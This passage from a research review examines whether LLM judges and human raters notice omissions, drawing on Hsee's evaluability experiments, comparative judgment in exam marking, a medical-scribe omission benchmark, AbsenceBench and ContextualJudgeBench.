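In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students to imagine a clearance sale at a shop where dinnerware usually cost $30 to $60 a set. One set had 24 pieces, all intact: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. This second set had 31 intact pieces, so it was worth at least as much to anyone willing to throw the broken ones away. Some students saw one set and others saw both, and all said how much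 they would pay.

| | 31 intact pieces, 9 broken | 24 intact pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $23.25 | $32.69 |
| Seen together | $32.03 | $29.70 |

The explanation is the evaluability hypothesis, put forward earlier in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996). An attribute is hard to evaluate if the judge doesn't know its usual range, and so can't tell whether a value is good or bad. When people see an option alone, they rely on attributes that are easy to evaluate, even if others matter more. In one test, students considered two applicants for a job programming in a special language called KY. One had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 2.5 out of 5; the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Among students who saw only one applicant, those who saw the one with the better grades would pay more. They knew what a 4.9 meant, but most would have had no idea whether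 10 programs was a lot.

Likewise, few shoppers know whether 24 intact pieces is a good number, but anyone can see that broken saucers are bad. The smaller set doesn't seem to be missing cups when shoppers see it alone.

The set without cups resembles a short, clean answer with an omission, and the larger set resembles a fuller answer with some visible errors. Students who saw both sets ordered them correctly. Seeing both raised the price of the larger set by $8.78 but lowered the price of the set without cups by only $2.99, which suggests that comparison mainly made students more forgiving of the breakages and did less to make them notice the omission.

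In another of Hsee's experiments, most of the change was a fall in the price of the worse option. Students who saw only one serving of ice cream would pay $2.26 for 7 ounces heaped in a 5-ounce cup or $1.66 for 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup. Students who saw both would pay $1.56 for the smaller serving and $1.85 for the larger. A judge can reach the correct order by rating the better option higher or the worse one lower, so a correct order doesn't show that the judge noticed what the worse option lacks.

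The basic finding seems solid. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023) is a close replication, described in its title as "mostly successful". But Hsee doesn't expect everyone to show the reversal. People in the ice cream business, for example, know what 8 ounces is worth and could ignore the cup size. On this account, comparison helps least when the judge already knows what a good answer contains, which fits the results for people who knew a lot about bicycles.

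Comparison can also change how good both options seem. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes six experiments by Hsee and France Leclerc on products that were better or worse than a natural reference point, such as the average product. The better products looked more attractive when shown alone, while the worse ones looked more attractive when shown side by side. If LLM judges behave the same way, showing them two poor summaries together could make both seem more acceptable than they are.

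### Differences that matter only side by side

Joint evaluation has its own characteristic error. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people who compare options overestimate how much the differences will matter to someone who encounters only one of them. They asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. One group saw four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each, on a scale from 1 to 9. Four other groups each saw a single figure.

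| Copies sold | Happiness, figures seen together | Happiness, figure seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Happiness rose by 5.2 points between sales of 80 and 240 copies when students saw the sales figures together, and by 0.7 when each saw only one. Hsee and Zhang think that people who see one value sort it roughly into good or bad, and distinguish degrees of good only when they can compare values. The bias disappeared when they replaced sales with grades from A to D, which students know how to judge without a comparison.

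When people rated each outcome alone, selling 80 copies scored 5 points higher than selling none, but when they rated the outcomes together, the difference was only 1.7 points. Comparison enlarged the differences between degrees of success but shrank the difference between failure and modest success.

The bias can lead to poor choices. In another experiment, students in China could either write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate or write about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Among students who were given one option and didn't know about the other, those who wrote about a success were much happier (2.41 against −0.71 on a scale from −4 to +4), and the size of the chocolate made no detectable difference to how much they enjoyed it.

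Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. The *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed, although the result for the book of poems was replicated.

Comparison could lead an LLM judge to treat a harmless omission as a fault. If a summary of a landlord's notice left out the sign in the hall, no tenant would mind, but a judge might mark the summary down after seeing it beside one that mentions the sign.

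However, distinction bias is an error in predicting how people will feel, and a reader's feelings are a poor guide to whether something was left out. A tenant may be happy with a summary that omits a warning about the tap water, and then drink the water. Hsee similarly says that joint evaluation tends to be closer to the options' objective quality, while separate evaluation tends to be closer to the experience of the person who ends up with one of them.

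### Comparative judgment in schools

Examiners have tried side-by-side judgment on real work. According to Bramley and Wheadon's *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015), Alastair Pollitt introduced it to educational assessment, building on Thurstone's method of paired comparisons. Examiners see two essays at a time and say which is better. A program then fits a statistical model, usually Bradley–Terry, and gives every essay a score.

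Supporters have reported impressive figures. Barber, in *Five go marking an exam question*, cites claims by Pollitt and others of reliability above 0.93, against 0.6 to 0.7 for conventional marking, and notes that critics dispute them. The usual measure is scale separation reliability,

(SD² − MSE) ÷ SD²,

where SD² is the variance of the essays' scores and MSE is the average squared standard error of a score. If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared error is 0.4, reliability is 0.90.

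A more direct check is to split the examiners into two random groups, compute scores from each group's verdicts, and correlate them. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, obtained the original data for 101 sessions, about three quarters of them in education. Median reliability was 0.91 on the first measure and 0.79 on the split-group check, which somewhat understates reliability because each group supplies only half the verdicts. Kinnear and colleagues advise collecting ten comparisons per item and aiming for at least 0.8 on the first measure.

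More comparisons don't always make judgments reliable. In three sessions in which members of the public compared coffees, ice creams and pizzas, reliability stayed below 0.8 even with over 100 comparisons per item, perhaps because people have different tastes. The same could happen when judges disagree about which facts belong in a summary.

The highest reliability figures often come from adaptive pairing, in which software uses earlier verdicts to match essays of similar apparent quality. This saves effort, since comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one yields little information, but it also inflates the reliability measure. In simulations by Bramley and Wheadon, adaptive pairing produced reliability above 0.8 from random data.

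Suppose, for example, that every verdict is a coin toss. Essays that win their first few tosses move up and are then compared with other lucky essays, while the unlucky ones are compared with each other. Both groups then win about half their comparisons, but under the model, a win over a highly placed essay implies higher quality. Few comparisons link the two groups, so little corrects the early luck. The scores spread out, which raises SD² and the apparent reliability.

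*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that such concerns led one company to make its pairing less adaptive and led No More Marking, the largest platform, to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme.

Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, asked whether putting two essays side by side improves judgment. They used 150 essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds. Examiners had already compared these essays in pairs, once with random pairing and once with adaptive pairing, and 17 other examiners had marked every essay in the ordinary way. For each random pair, Benton and Gallacher replaced the real verdict with one based on a single examiner's marks, where the essay with the higher mark won. They then checked how well each set of scores matched the candidates' other results in English.

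| Method | Examiner time per essay | Correlation with English Language coursework | Correlation with English Literature result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 min | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the examiner's use of the scale | 7 min | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two adjusted marks | 14 min | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons, adaptive pairs | 25 min | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 23 min | 0.57 | 0.61 |
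| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 94 min | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The rebuilt comparisons did about as well as the real ones. With fewer than 130 candidates in each correlation, the small differences could easily be due to chance. Benton and Gallacher conclude that comparative judgment works because it collects many verdicts on each essay and combines them well. Adaptive pairing had a reported reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.72 for random pairing, but it predicted the other results slightly less well.

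Comparing a pair of essays took 3.5 minutes, while marking one essay took roughly 7 minutes, an estimate from a questionnaire. But each essay needed more than 13 comparisons, so comparison took about as long overall as marking every essay three times, and its results predicted no better than those from marking every essay twice. Examiners who compared essays showed no more preference for long ones than examiners who marked them.

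These results seem to conflict with the Mechanical Turk experiments, in which comparison usually produced fewer errors. Evaluability may explain the difference. An online worker has little idea what number to give the area of a circle, while an experienced examiner knows what a typical essay looks like and has a mark scheme. The examiners had also each marked all 150 essays, so by the end they had many other essays in mind and were not judging each one entirely independently.

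None of this research tests whether comparison reveals omissions. The examiners said which essay was better, not what the worse one lacked.

### What carries over to language models

The statistics also apply to LLM judges, because they don't depend on who or what is judging. Adaptive pairing can turn an LLM judge's random verdicts into a convincing scale, just as it can with an examiner's. But the split-group check needs judges that can disagree. Two batches of verdicts from the same model may correlate almost perfectly because the model overlooks the same omissions in both.

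The psychology is much less certain to carry over to LLM judges. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues suggest that some students may have trusted the description to include whatever was relevant, as people do in ordinary conversation. An LLM judge may or may not make that assumption. The students also had no full record of the car to check the description against, whereas an LLM judge often has the source. They were more like a judge that sees only the answer.

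It is unclear how far a model's expertise would help it notice omissions without a second answer. A model trained on thousands of car reviews might resemble the bicycle experts, who were fairly even-handed about features the description didn't mention. But general knowledge, such as that reliability matters in cars, may not help it identify which line of a particular landlord's notice a tenant needs. A model that scores each answer in a separate prompt also hasn't just processed the others, unlike an examiner marking a pile of essays. Independent scoring by a model may therefore be a purer case of separate evaluation than ordinary marking is, leaving more room for comparison to help.

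The human results give reason to test language models but can't replace those tests. Even among people, students rating imaginary cars are doing a very different task from lawyers comparing legal work or physicians checking drafted messages to patients. But the car experiments would be easy to adapt. A researcher could show a judge an incomplete answer alone, then beside a fuller one, then with a list of criteria, and compare the scores. The researcher should also ask the judge what the answer leaves out, which the car experiments didn't ask the students.

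## What judges miss when they see one answer

To measure how well a judge notices omissions when it sees only one answer, researchers need texts they know are incomplete. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published several hundred such texts in a study of medical notes drafted by AI scribes. In three human audits they cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes.

The researchers work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and they designed one of the two methods they recommend. They have released their prompts and nearly all of their judgments, so others can check the results.

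### Planting one error per note

Clinicians' own notes may not be a reliable standard of completeness. The team checked 98 notes from two public collections of acted or simulated consultations against the transcripts. By the auditing model's strict standard, every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

So the team built a standard from the transcripts instead. For each consultation, a model listed the facts that a complete note should contain, without seeing any note. Three more model calls audited the list, and another repaired the clinician's note to match it. To test the extraction, the team ran it on consultations whose human authors had written their own lists of facts. On the 27 consultations that passed the audit, it recovered 646 of 650 facts.

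The researchers then made flawed copies of the repaired notes, each with a single error. To create an error of commission, they added or altered one statement. To create an omission, they found every statement of a particular fact in the note, then deleted either all of them or only the main one.

Two models from different families reviewed each new omission. For a complete removal, this meant checking whether the fact was gone from the note, whether the deletion had removed anything else, and whether the note still read naturally. The models didn't see the transcript during these checks. It always contains the deleted fact, and when the models could see it, they rejected good deletions for that reason.

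Only 71 of 126 complete removals passed. The team discarded the rest, which often failed because some trace of the fact survived. The final test set has 293 notes with an omission, 202 with a commission, and 112 intact notes. Two models also graded how much each lost fact mattered. A fact is "critical" if getting it wrong could change treatment or create a safety risk.

The researchers varied three things about the judge, which gives eight designs:

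- **What it checks:** whether the transcript supports everything in the note, or that and whether anything important is missing.
- **How it answers:** yes or no, or a score from 0 to 10.
- **How often they ask it:** once, or eight times with the answers averaged.

All eight used the same GPT-family model, with no reasoning before the answer.

The judge always saw the transcript and one note, never a flawed note beside its intact version. The reported total of 14,568 judgments matches 607 notes judged separately with eight designs in three runs. The researchers compared the scores of the flawed and intact versions only afterwards, to see which was lower. Paired discrimination here therefore measures independent scoring, and the study does not test side-by-side judging.

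### Good at commissions, near chance on omissions

Across the eight designs, paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, where 0.5 is chance. The table shows five of the eight designs, with the flag rates on single notes in the last two columns.

| Judge design | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Flags notes with an omission | Flags intact notes |
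|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy only, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

A judge that flags 40% of incomplete notes but also 32% of complete ones does little to distinguish the two. Changing the threshold doesn't solve this for any of the designs. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well scores separate two groups whatever the threshold, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For omissions, it ranged from 0.503 to 0.575.

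Coarse scores explain part of the failure. When the team asked the judge for one score covering both accuracy and completeness, the flawed and intact notes tied in 63% of omission pairs. Averaging eight scores cut the ties to 41%. The flawed note then scored lower in 43% of pairs, up from 27%, but it also scored higher in 16%, up from 10%. The judge had therefore detected only slightly more than its single scores showed.

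The gap between commissions and omissions looks robust. The team built all the commission pairs in an earlier round than most of the omission pairs, so a difference in construction could have produced the gap. Restricting the test to the newer omissions widened it slightly. The gap also persisted when the team gave two of the designs to a Gemini model, which reached 0.96 on commissions and 0.68 on omissions when scoring accuracy and completeness.

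That Gemini judge did much better on single notes, though, flagging 20% of notes with an omission and 2% of intact ones. It also had a small reasoning allowance that couldn't be switched off, so it's unclear whether the model or the reasoning made the difference. The claim that judges can't detect omissions in a single note holds for the GPT-family model at these settings, not for LLM judges in general.

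### Asking differently

Most of the obvious remedies had small effects. Telling the judge to check completeness raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.05 on average, and so did asking for a score instead of a yes or no. Asking the judge eight times added about 0.04. None of these changes made the flags on single notes usable.

The researchers tested the effect of wording on Composo's own production judge, whose prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". When they deleted the line, paired discrimination went from 0.518 to 0.505. When they then added an instruction to report important omissions, it rose to 0.556. Detection on single notes also rose, from 13% to 26%, with no increase in false alarms, but the judge was already flagging 12% of intact notes.

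The team also used a program called GEPA to rewrite the prompts. It runs a prompt on examples, has a second model read the mistakes and propose a new version, and keeps the new version if it scores better. The best rewrite of the strongest of the eight designs gained 0.004 on held-back consultations. Another rewrite, for a judge that checks one fact at a time, gained 0.052 on the 20 consultations used to select it but lost 0.023 on the 47 held back.

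Letting the judge reason before it answered did more. On the held-back notes, it raised the plain accuracy-and-completeness judge from 0.570 to 0.670, but it barely helped a prompt the team had written by hand to find omissions. Reasoning also improved the detection of commissions, enough to widen the gap between the two kinds of error.

### Listing the facts first

What worked best was to stop asking an open question. The team's pipeline has four steps:

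1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note.
2. A second model drops weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent, and another model call looks again at any that seem absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This caught 24.6% of notes with an omission, and 39.7% of those missing a critical fact, while flagging 2.7% of intact notes.

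The last step, applying the rule about critical facts, catches more omissions than averaging the same verdicts into a coverage score. On the held-back notes, with false alarms fixed at 2.1%, the rule caught 20.6% of omissions and a threshold on the average caught 7.6%. One missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Intact notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission 0.929.

The second method came from one of the optimiser's prompts, which told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. The judge couldn't do this during the optimiser's search because it had no room to reason. When given that room, it scored most intact notes exactly 10 out of 10, so the team could flag any note that scored lower. With a majority vote over three runs, this single-call version caught 36.9% of omissions with 6.2% false alarms, at about a tenth of the pipeline's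 price per note. But its flag is only a score below 10, whereas the pipeline identifies the missing fact.

Both methods still miss most omissions. The pipeline could catch 59% of them if it also flagged notes that lacked a "supporting" fact, but it would then flag 36% of intact notes, because good notes often leave such facts out. Choosing *K* in *OmitEHR* poses the same problem, since someone has to decide how many facts a summary must include.

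### A rival to the second answer

Listing facts gives the judge a concrete statement to look for, which is what a second answer is supposed to do. The judge then answers "Does this summary tell top-floor tenants to run their taps?" instead of "Is anything missing from this summary?"

The source is also a better basis for the statements than a rival answer, because a list drawn from it can include a fact that every answer left out and doesn't bring in the rival's padding. The list works even when there is only one answer to judge. Its main limitation is that it requires a source, or at least a reliable way of knowing what belongs in the answer.

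One experiment by Fox and colleagues is closely relevant to side-by-side judging, although it had no second answer. They put the pipeline's list of facts into an ordinary judge's prompt but still asked for one overall score. Paired discrimination on the held-back notes rose from 0.570 to 0.634. It reached 0.786 when the judge had to give a verdict on each fact in a similar list. Having the facts in the prompt therefore accounted for about 30% of the improvement, and the separate verdicts accounted for the rest.

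The 0.634 comes from a single run, so the split is approximate. A judge that compares two answers and writes "B is better" is much like the judge with the list and one score, because the missing fact is in the prompt but the judge isn't required to look for it. If the split also holds for comparisons, a second answer would help much more when the judge has to go through that answer's facts one by one.

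Chen and colleagues found something similar when they gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lists of 15 words and a rule. The model scored 0.40 when it wrote out the words that fit the rule, 0.53 when it filled in a form with a box for every word, and 0.76 when it judged each word in a separate prompt. The prompts in the first two conditions included every word as well. The model could also write the rule correctly, since it scored 0.999 when the researchers asked it to write the rule as a short Python program and ran the program on the words.

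Models also reviewed answer keys with planted errors, and they caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. On the word lists, after subtracting false alarms on correct keys, the detection rate was 30% for wrongly included items and 9% for omitted ones, and the 9% is not clearly above zero. When the keys were lists of synonyms, the models raised more false alarms about omissions than correct detections. The medical notes showed the same asymmetry, but these tests involved no medicine or long documents.

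These results also point to a weakness in the pipeline, because its first step is to write a list, which the models did badly. Fox and colleagues' extraction step did recover nearly every fact on the human authors' lists, perhaps because it listed about 42 required facts per consultation, compared with the human authors' 24. A longer list is less likely to miss something, but it leaves more work for the step that decides which facts matter. The team's cruder version, which checked about 62 unaudited facts and required full coverage, flagged 98.7% of intact notes.

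### Does the test favour the pipeline?

The researchers created omissions by listing facts from a transcript and deleting one. The pipeline also lists facts from the transcript and looks for the missing one, using the same model for extraction that built the answer keys. Because the pipeline repeats the steps used to build the test, it could do well on that test and badly elsewhere.

Fox and colleagues reply that the cruder version used different prompts and a different model for extraction, yet ordered the held-back pairs about as well as the pipeline (0.801 against 0.786). They also cite the extraction test against human authors' lists and an independent study in which ordinary judges did equally badly. Finally, they had a physician review ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician didn't know which judge had given which verdict or whether the note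 had been edited, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

This evidence answers the narrow objection about shared prompts and models better than the broad one. The cruder version also lists facts from the transcript, so it would benefit from the same resemblance. The independent study confirms that ordinary judges fail but doesn't show that listing facts works. The physician also co-wrote the paper. In six of the ten notes, the pipeline had named the fact that the team removed, such as an allergy to clindamycin. But one of the ten was an intact note that the pipeline had flagged, so in that case the physician agreed with what the benchmark counts as a false alarm.

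Real notes are a better test because their omissions weren't created by deleting a listed fact. The team used 261 notes written by three commercial scribes. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of them and found nothing wrong with the other 174.

| Method | Planted omissions: caught / false alarms | Real notes: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% / 6.5% | 29.9% / 9.8% |
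| Pipeline | 24.6% / 2.7% | 51.7% / 22.4% |
| Single-call version | 36.9% / 6.2% | 85.1% / 44.2% |

Both methods caught more omissions and raised far more false alarms. Some of those alarms may be correct, since real notes leave out a good deal and the panel may have missed some of it. The ordinary judge's improvement is hard to interpret because many of the 87 notes also contained other errors, and it may have flagged those instead. After the researchers adjusted the threshold for the real notes, the single-call version caught 32.2% with 5.2% false alarms, which is still better than the ordinary judge.

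The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes. The most encouraging result is that in 34 of those 45, it named a fact that matched the panel's finding. The matching relied on overlapping words, so the figure is approximate, but it is still evidence, largely independent of the planted omissions, that the pipeline can identify what is missing. No outside clinician has yet checked whether doctors would consider the benchmark's omissions documentation failures, which the researchers describe as their main unresolved question.

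### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

The team deleted the main statement of a fact from 57 of the test notes but left a full restatement elsewhere in each note. The pipeline flagged none of them. The single-call version flagged four, or 7%, which is about its false-alarm rate.

Fox and colleagues argue against counting the judges as right just because the fact is still somewhere in the note. In 55 of the 61 cases in the full collection, the surviving statement sits under a different heading, so a reader who looks in the expected place won't find it. Yet in 37 of the 61, it was in the assessment and plan, where someone reading the whole note would probably come across it. Calling all of these cases omissions seems an overstatement, since they are closer to misfiled information. The team suggests checking each part of the note separately but hasn't tried it.

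### How often physicians notice

If people also miss omissions more often than other errors, the asymmetry may have little to do with language models. Fox and colleagues collected the published evidence on this question, which is limited. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

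That suggests the asymmetry is specific to LLM judges. But those physicians worked without a source document, while the LLM judges had the transcript. A reader with no source may miss a wrong dose because they have nothing to check it against, which would narrow the gap between the two rates.

In another study, by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who had the source in front of them found 50.4% of omissions, a figure that Fox and colleagues consider optimistic. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports found 62% on average, ranging from 42% to 92%. Missing words are easier to spot because the sentence usually looks wrong. The best methods for AI notes catch 25% to 37%, but the tasks differ too much to rank the results. The studies do show that human review doesn't guarantee completeness either.

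### Chatbot answers with no transcript

The independent study, *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), comes from Johns Hopkins University. It tested whether LLM judges could identify incomplete answers to patients' medical questions. The judge saw only the question and one answer, without a transcript, so it had to rely on its own knowledge of what a safe answer should contain.

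The tests used three models and three kinds of instruction: a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist written for each question. On 540 answers in which clinicians had marked the omissions, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56. On 1,281 answers from HealthBench, the highest AUC was 0.66, but a model had helped produce those labels. To catch 90% of incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers.

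Checklists that a model wrote for each question didn't help here, with an AUC of 0.50 or 0.51 for all three judges. Checklists did far better on HealthBench, but DeLucia and colleagues set that result aside because the same checklists had defined which answers counted as complete. The failure of the model-written checklists and the success of the pipeline suggest that a checklist reveals omissions only if it contains the right items. Most of those items can be found in a transcript but not in the question alone.

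In the same study, when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission in only about a quarter of cases. Their explanations partly overlapped in 45% of cases and had nothing in common in 30%. These percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini sorted the explanations into the three groups. In one case, a pregnant user had asked about lifting weights. The clinician said the answer needed a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge cited missing advice on when to stop exercising and the lack of any mention of conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A system that rewrote answers to fix the omissions the judge cited would often fail to address the clinician's concern.

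Adding examples to the prompt, along with an instruction to search for missing information, made judges flag many more answers, but it usually didn't make them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. Llama 3.3 was an exception on HealthBench with the three-point scale, where its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, though the paper's summary doesn't mention this.

### A result in the other direction

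Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, studied chatbot replies about mental health and found that judges detected omissions better than hallucinations (invented or false statements). On their own dataset, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of about 0.59 for omissions and 0.17 for hallucinations.

Fox and colleagues attribute this to a difference in task and measure, which is partly right. A judge can get a high F1 by flagging many replies when errors are common in the test, and GPT-4o-mini flagged 67% of replies with an omission. Its published precision implies that it also flagged about 57% of replies without one. In contrast, it caught only 9% of hallucinations, with no false alarms. Its accuracy was equally poor on both tasks, at 55%.

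But the difference remains on the study's second dataset. There, GPT-4o-mini caught 49% of omissions, with a false-alarm rate of about 18% by the same calculation, but only 1.6% of hallucinations. None of the eight designs detected omissions in a single answer as well on medical notes.

The kind of omission may explain this. The study's example is a reply to someone with thoughts of self-harm that omits a crisis line and doesn't suggest professional help. A judge can detect that a crisis line is missing without reading any source, but it would need a source to detect that a particular patient's clindamycin allergy is missing. The judge also had no source for checking invented statements, which would make hallucinations harder to catch than they were in the notes. When Hussain and colleagues trained conventional classifiers on features that a language model had extracted from the replies,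 hallucinations were again easier to detect than omissions, with F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.64 on their own dataset.

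## Whether a second text makes the omission visible

Judges that see only one answer often miss what it leaves out, even when they have the source. A second text should help most when it is an intact copy of the same answer, because the two then differ only in what the incomplete version lacks. A rival answer should help less because it uses different words and may have gaps of its own. A source should also help less, since it contains a lot that no answer needs.

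### An intact original

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. For the poems, the prompt described the copy as a student's recitation from memory. In one example, the student skips from "And so, to you, who always were" to "In memory of early times", and the model should reply with the line between them, "To me, I give these weedy rhymes".

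A short program that compares the two texts line by line could solve the task, but the models' F1 scores were much lower than such a program's would be.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
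| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Models found added lines far more easily than deleted ones. Fu and colleagues inserted text from Harry Potter into the poems and the code and tested three models. All three scored nearly 99.5 on the poems. On deletions from poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning had scored 73.5, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8 and GPT-4.1-mini 30.2. Across poems and code, scores averaged about 57 points lower for deletions than for insertions. Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of insertions, since a line about Harry Potter looks out of place in an old poem even to someone who has never seen the original.

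Fu and colleagues suspect that a model's attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where a line is missing. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each deletion. Claude's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1, and Llama's from 40.2 to 62.1. A row of underscores also helped, though less. These gains fit the explanation, but the marker also makes the task easier because the model only has to look up what comes next in the original. Fox and colleagues point out that a judge can't use this fix because the location of the gap is unknown.

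Some of the other results are useful for designing judges. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging because a real answer may lack only one important fact. But they did better on shorter poems, and most answers are much shorter than these documents. They also did better when the instructions came before the two texts. On one set of poems, Claude scored 78.8 with the instructions first and 66.1 with them last. A judge may therefore do better if the instruction to look for omissions comes before the answers.

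A rival answer also doesn't match the first answer exactly, whereas this task was simple because every surviving line matched the original. Fu and colleagues warn that their scores may overestimate how well models would do in more natural settings.

These scores are also old, and models have improved a great deal since. In June 2026, the leaderboard on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still had Gemini 2.5 Flash at the top, so it doesn't show how 2026 models perform. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a collection of benchmark results, lists a May 2026 pipeline that combines the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet with code and scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers, but only 44.7 on code changes. A judge that can run programs may easily compare two nearly identical texts, but matching lines won't help it when two answers state the same fact in different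 words.

### A rival answer

In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested judges on ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of 2,000 pairs of differently worded answers. The judge always sees the source. It has to prefer the more faithful answer, then the more complete one if both are equally faithful, and then the more concise one if they are also equally complete. In 501 pairs, both answers are faithful but one is more complete.

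In one of these pairs, a user asks about the legal age to own a pistol in Michigan. According to the source, an 18-year-old can buy one from a private seller, but a buyer must be 21 to get one from a federally licensed dealer. The complete answer gives both ages and the other gives only 18.

Xu and colleagues took care that a judge couldn't succeed just by choosing the longer answer. For many of the question-answering pairs, they had a model cut key details from a good answer and pad the rest. The incomplete answers in this group average 113 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 98 for the complete ones. The summaries came from collections that people had already rated for completeness, and the complete and incomplete versions are about equally long.

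Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a pair counted as correct only if the judge chose the complete answer both times. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Answers to questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 60.6% |
| o3-mini | 40.4% | 59.8% |
| SFRJudge-70B, a model trained to judge | 40.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 39.6% | 56.2% |
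| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.2% | 41.0% |

Even o1, the best judge overall, failed on about half the question-answering pairs when given both answers and the source. Its scores rose only to 50.0% and 64.5% when the researchers prompted it to judge completeness alone, so having to apply several criteria in order doesn't explain the failures.

The order of the summaries had a considerable effect on o1's choices. When the complete summary came second, o1 chose it 80.9% of the time, but in 17% of all the summary pairs it chose correctly only in that order. This resembles the way people spot additions to a picture more easily than removals. But OpenAI's models tended to favour the second answer across the whole benchmark, so position bias alone could produce this pattern.

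Judges often reached correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the explanations that six judges had written for their correct verdicts and asked whether each verdict was based on the right criterion. When only verdicts that passed this check counted as correct, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average across the benchmark. Judges generally used the right criterion for faithfulness, but not for completeness or conciseness.

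This check was also lenient, because GPT-4o was told to accept an explanation if it favoured the chosen answer for being "more complete, thorough, or comprehensive". A judge could pass by writing that one answer was more thorough, without mentioning that the other left out the dealer's age limit. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence on whether judges order such pairs correctly, weaker evidence on whether they notice the omission, and none on whether they can name it.

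It also leaves open how much the second answer helped, since Xu and colleagues didn't ask the same judges to assess one answer at a time. The nearest comparison is with reward models, which score each answer separately. A reward model with 27 billion parameters scored the complete answer higher in 64.4% of the question-answering pairs and 69.7% of the summary pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the complete answer came second, o1 chose it in 60.0% of the question-answering pairs and 80.9% of the summary pairs. Seeing both answers therefore gave no clear advantage in question answering, though the two models differ in too many ways for this to be a fair test.

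Xu and colleagues also tried RevisEval, in which a model revises one of the two answers into a reference and then uses that reference to compare them. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on the summaries from 56.2% to 63.3% but lowered it on the questions from 39.6% to 36.8%.

### Several rival answers

A single rival answer may omit the same fact, so showing the judge several should help more. Zhang and colleagues built a similar system, called crowd comparison, in which the judge reads comparisons with extra answers before choosing between two candidates. To find out which comparisons help, they gave GPT-4o different selections of 16.

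| Comparisons given to the judge | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 73.6% |
| Those the candidate won | 76.5% |
| Equal numbers of wins and losses | 78.1% |
| A random selection | 78.6% |
| Those the candidate lost | 79.2% |
| Those the candidate lost, with the verdicts removed | 80.3% |

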